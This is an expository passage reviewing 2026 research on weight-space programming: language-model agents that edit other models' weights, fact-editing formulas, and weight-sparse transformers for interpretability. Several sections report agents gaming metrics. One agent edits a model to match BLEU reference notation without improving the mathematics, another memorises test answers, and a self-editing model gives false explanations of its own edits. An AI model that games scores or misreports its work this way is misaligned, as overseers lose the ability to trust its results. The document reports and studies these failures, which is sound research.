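Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-WSP*, applied 352 random edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of two sets of problems. Most had no clear effect or made the model worse, but a few helped. The best one multiplied 64 rows of one matrix by −2 and raised the model's MATH-500 score from about 7 to 14.0 percent.

Takehi and colleagues had also published a simpler edit by Astra, which sets 256 columns of a matrix to zero. It scored 13.8 percent in the same tests, no better than the best random edit. Astra's main edit scored 49.5 percent, far above any edit the random search found. The direction it removed came from the model's activations, and the random search could not produce such a direction.

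Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra repeat the search for a mathematics edit three times. All three edits changed the same matrix in the last of the model's 24 layers:

| Search | Numbers changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.5 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.0 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.3 points |

Researchers can infer little about how well an edit works from its size, or about what the next search will find from one successful search.

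Hu and colleagues ran 16 searches across seven benchmarks and two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In six searches, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped. On the larger model, no edit gained more than about 3 points on new questions. One mathematics edit gained 30 points in a practice test but then lost 0.35 points on MATH-500.

The 9-billion-parameter model already scored 97.7 percent on MATH-500 and had no common failure like the loops for an edit to remove, so its result doesn't show that larger models resist editing. A fairer test would use a large model with a known fault.

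The results for the small model support the same conclusion. Its mathematics edit also raised its score on SciBench, a set of university science problems, from 1.4 to 21.5 percent. An edit that Astra developed specifically for SciBench reached only 18.5 percent. The same loops probably lowered the model's scores on both tests.

### When the score improves and the answers do not

*Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) added the controls that the first experiments lacked. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had full access to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, and had to raise the model's score on differential equations. The agent could use gradients to fit an edit but could change no more than 131,072 weights.

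The score was BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference text. The references had braces around every index, as in `C_{1}` and `x^{2}`, while the model usually wrote `C_1` and `x^2`. In three runs, the agent discovered this and edited the model to add the braces. One edit changed only two rows of the table that turns tokens into numbers.

On new problems of one type, these edits raised the score by 24 to 32 percent. A separate check, which substituted each answer back into its equation, showed that the edits didn't improve the mathematics: the edited models solved 76 to 83 percent of these equations, compared with 81 percent for the original. Random edits of the same size in the same places hardly changed the score, so the agent's edits were precise. The model didn't use the notation when the prompt asked for it.

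Koltcov and colleagues also increased one of these edits to one and a half times its original strength. The share of correct solutions fell from 88 to 40 percent, but the score was still higher than the unedited model's, so someone checking only the score would have missed the decline.

The same method produced a real improvement on another task, labeling short comments with one of seven emotions. Before editing, the mathematics model named a permitted label only 39 percent of the time and did no better than chance. Edits raised its score on new comments from 0.10 to between 0.40 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Forcing the unedited model to choose a permitted label left its score at 0.10. The edits worked because the model's activations already contained information about the emotion, and the new weights connected that information to the right words.

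Most of this repair didn't need a language model once the location was known. Koltcov and colleagues fitted a standard statistical classifier and wrote it into the rows the agent had chosen, and it scored 0.42. The agent mainly contributed by choosing where to make the edit and what form it should take.

In another task, the agent had to remove as many neurons as possible without lowering the accuracy of the model's preferences among the seven labels. One run removed 21 percent of the neurons in the feed-forward parts of the layers, and this accuracy did not fall on either set of new comments. But when the model answered freely, it named a permitted emotion only 2 percent of the time on one of these sets. The test did not detect this because it measured only which label the model preferred.

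### Editing one fact or one task

Researchers edited language models by formula before they asked other language models to do it. Koltcov and colleagues describe ROME, a 2022 method that locates the middle layers where a model seems to recall a fact, then changes one matrix there. In 2023, MEMIT extended the approach to thousands of facts. An edit counts as successful if it changes only the chosen fact.

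In simplified form, the change to a matrix $W$ is

$$W' = W + u\,k^{\top}$$

Here $k$ is the pattern of activations that the subject of the fact produces, scaled to length 1, and $u$ is the correction. For any input $x$, the matrix's output changes by $u\,(k \cdot x)$. If $x$ matches $k$ exactly, the output receives the whole correction. If $x$ has an overlap of 0.3 with $k$, the output receives 30 percent of the correction, even if the edit was not meant to affect that input.

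The formula also shows why related facts can stay the same. Suppose someone edits a model to change a company's head office from Paris to Oslo. A question about which country's labour law applies there may produce different activations and never use the edited entry. Changing a variable in a program avoids this problem because every line that needs the value reads it from the same place. Hu and colleagues cite MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark that tests edited facts with questions requiring several steps, as earlier evidence that successfully editing one fact may not update the facts that depend on it.

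Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, studied the same problems with whole tasks. A language model can often learn a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from examples in its prompt. The researchers asked four leading models to edit the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do such tasks without the examples. Each editing model received 16 examples and could not use gradients.

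The editors often used the same construction:

1. Run the model with and without examples in the prompt, and subtract the activations. The difference, called a task vector, represents what the examples contribute.
2. Find a hidden unit that the model hardly uses.
3. Set its incoming weights so that it responds to the format of the prompt.
4. Set its outgoing weights so that it adds the task vector to the residual stream.

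The result works like one new rule placed above the existing network: if the prompt has this format, do this task. The unit squares the overlap between the input and its pattern, so an overlap of 0.1 adds only about 1 percent of the task vector, whereas the simple formula for editing a fact would add 10 percent.

The four editors' completed edits averaged 88.5 to 93.0 percent accuracy on new words. The unedited model scored 89.3 percent with 16 examples in its prompt, and ordinary training on the same examples gave 86.5 to 88.2 percent. The editors had an advantage because they already knew the tasks and often added examples of their own.

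However, the new rule depended on the wording of the prompt. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy with one editor's edits fell to 13 percent, while the original model, given examples, still scored 89 percent. They then told an editor that it would be scored on four wordings. Average accuracy on those four rose from 32 to 78 percent, but on five unlisted wordings it was only 20.9 percent.

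Similarly, an editor that received the test inputs without answers stored the answers for capitals, opposites and translations one by one. On these tasks, it scored 100 percent on the words it had seen and between 0 and 17 percent on other words.

The edits also had side effects that can go unnoticed in the usual quick check for damage, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. The new units responded more to the prompt format than to the task itself. Their typical activation was 6.1 when the prompt contained the task they were written for, 4.0 when it contained one of the other five, and zero on ordinary text. One editor's edits lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 13 points on average, but only 2 of its 16 edited models became more than slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

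Larger edits did more harm on that check. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 parameters made text prediction more than 5 percent worse, but 5 of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did. One unfinished edit to a model with 14 billion parameters reached 99 percent on its own task but left the model almost unable to predict ordinary text.

The recognisable part of an edit usually, but not always, accounts for its effect. For 47 edits, Skianis and Likas separated the recognisable units from everything else that had changed. In 37 cases, the recognisable part alone kept at least 90 percent of the accuracy. In five, both parts were necessary. In the other five, the accuracy came from the rest of the edit, and the recognisable part looked like a plausible mechanism but contributed little.

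Edits also interfere with one another. Two tasks written separately into the same model rarely both worked, although two tasks written together did as well as training on both. Ling and colleagues saw a related problem when they let Qwen3.5-0.8B edit itself over several rounds, keeping any edit that raised its score on 64 practice questions by at least one. In more than 40 percent of the rounds that kept an edit, the model got worse on other questions. Testing on 256 questions reduced the problem, but on mathematics competition problems a third of such rounds still did harm. Patched policy code has the same problem, but in a language model nobody can read the earlier patches.

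### Training a language model to be readable

Developers can train a network whose parts are less tangled, instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations.

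Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, which left a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Deleting just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the network was using it.

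The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model chooses the matching mark.

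Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. From this fault in the circuit, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

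This is the closest language-model research has come to the way Marton and colleagues predicted an agent's failure from a short tree. Gao and colleagues used the circuit to find the fault, but not to repair it. They started from a chosen task each time, and each of the three circuits they explained in detail took one researcher about a day.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a weight-sparse transformer people could read without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. A typical description might say that the weight matters after verbs of speaking.

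To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function marked it as important. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's prediction error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it only in the described places lowers the error to 2.02, the description recovers 80 percent of the effect. Restoring it only in the other places should recover almost nothing. A description passed if restoring the weight in the described places recovered at least 75 percent, restoring it only in the other places recovered at most 25 percent, and the description applied to no more than half of the text.

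The table shows how many nonzero weights had a description that passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code, by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85 percent of the remaining weights have no reliable short description. Weights with a large effect on the model were easier to describe, and in the sparse models about a quarter of them had a reliable short description. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it does in those cases, so an editor would still have to work out how to change it.

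These sparse models are easier to read, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model.

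They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a first experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with extra components that translate activations between the two. They found the channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value, and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The same approach worked less well for a second feature.

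### Agents built on language models

A fault in an agent built on a language model can lie outside the model's weights, because the agent's policy also includes its written instructions, the program that carries out its actions and the text it has accumulated so far. People can read these other parts but not the weights, which is one reason most repairs of such agents change instructions or code.

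An edit to the weights also has to work over many steps. SciCode, one of Hu and colleagues' tests, requires a chain of working code to solve a scientific problem. During development, Astra received the results of separate unit tests, and its edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B raised the pass rate on these tests from 11 to 50 percent. The edited model still scored zero on complete chains. If a chain had five steps and each succeeded half the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 3 percent of the time. For the 9-billion-parameter model, success on complete chains rose from 1.5 to 3.1 percent. Hu and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested weight-space programming on complex agent tasks.

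The self-editing Qwen model is a simple agent. In each round, it sees a list of its own matrices and its results on practice questions, chooses a matrix, proposes a change and explains the change in words. In one run, its edits raised its score on GSM8K from 11.8 to 61.0 percent. The model explained the most important edit by claiming that someone had multiplied certain weights by −1.9795 by mistake and that the edit would undo this, but the edit multiplied them by nearly the same number again. Its explanation for another edit was a sentence about the price of a chair, copied from one of its own answers to a practice question.

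Ling and colleagues learned more by changing the agent's input. When the list showed the matrices in order, 62 percent of the agent's valid edits went to the first layer, but only 2.9 percent did after they shuffled the list. The agent had mostly been choosing whatever came first. They found this cause of its choices without inspecting any activations, but the test doesn't show which part of the network produces the preference or how to remove it.

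Finding that part could be difficult because the information behind a choice may be spread over several layers, as it seemed to be when GPT-OSS-20B chose moves on a grid. Gao and colleagues propose a narrower goal for large models: training a sparse counterpart for a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the pursuit of goals. Most of the agent would remain unread, and nobody has yet shown that this approach works on a behaviour more complicated than choosing a quotation mark or a colon.
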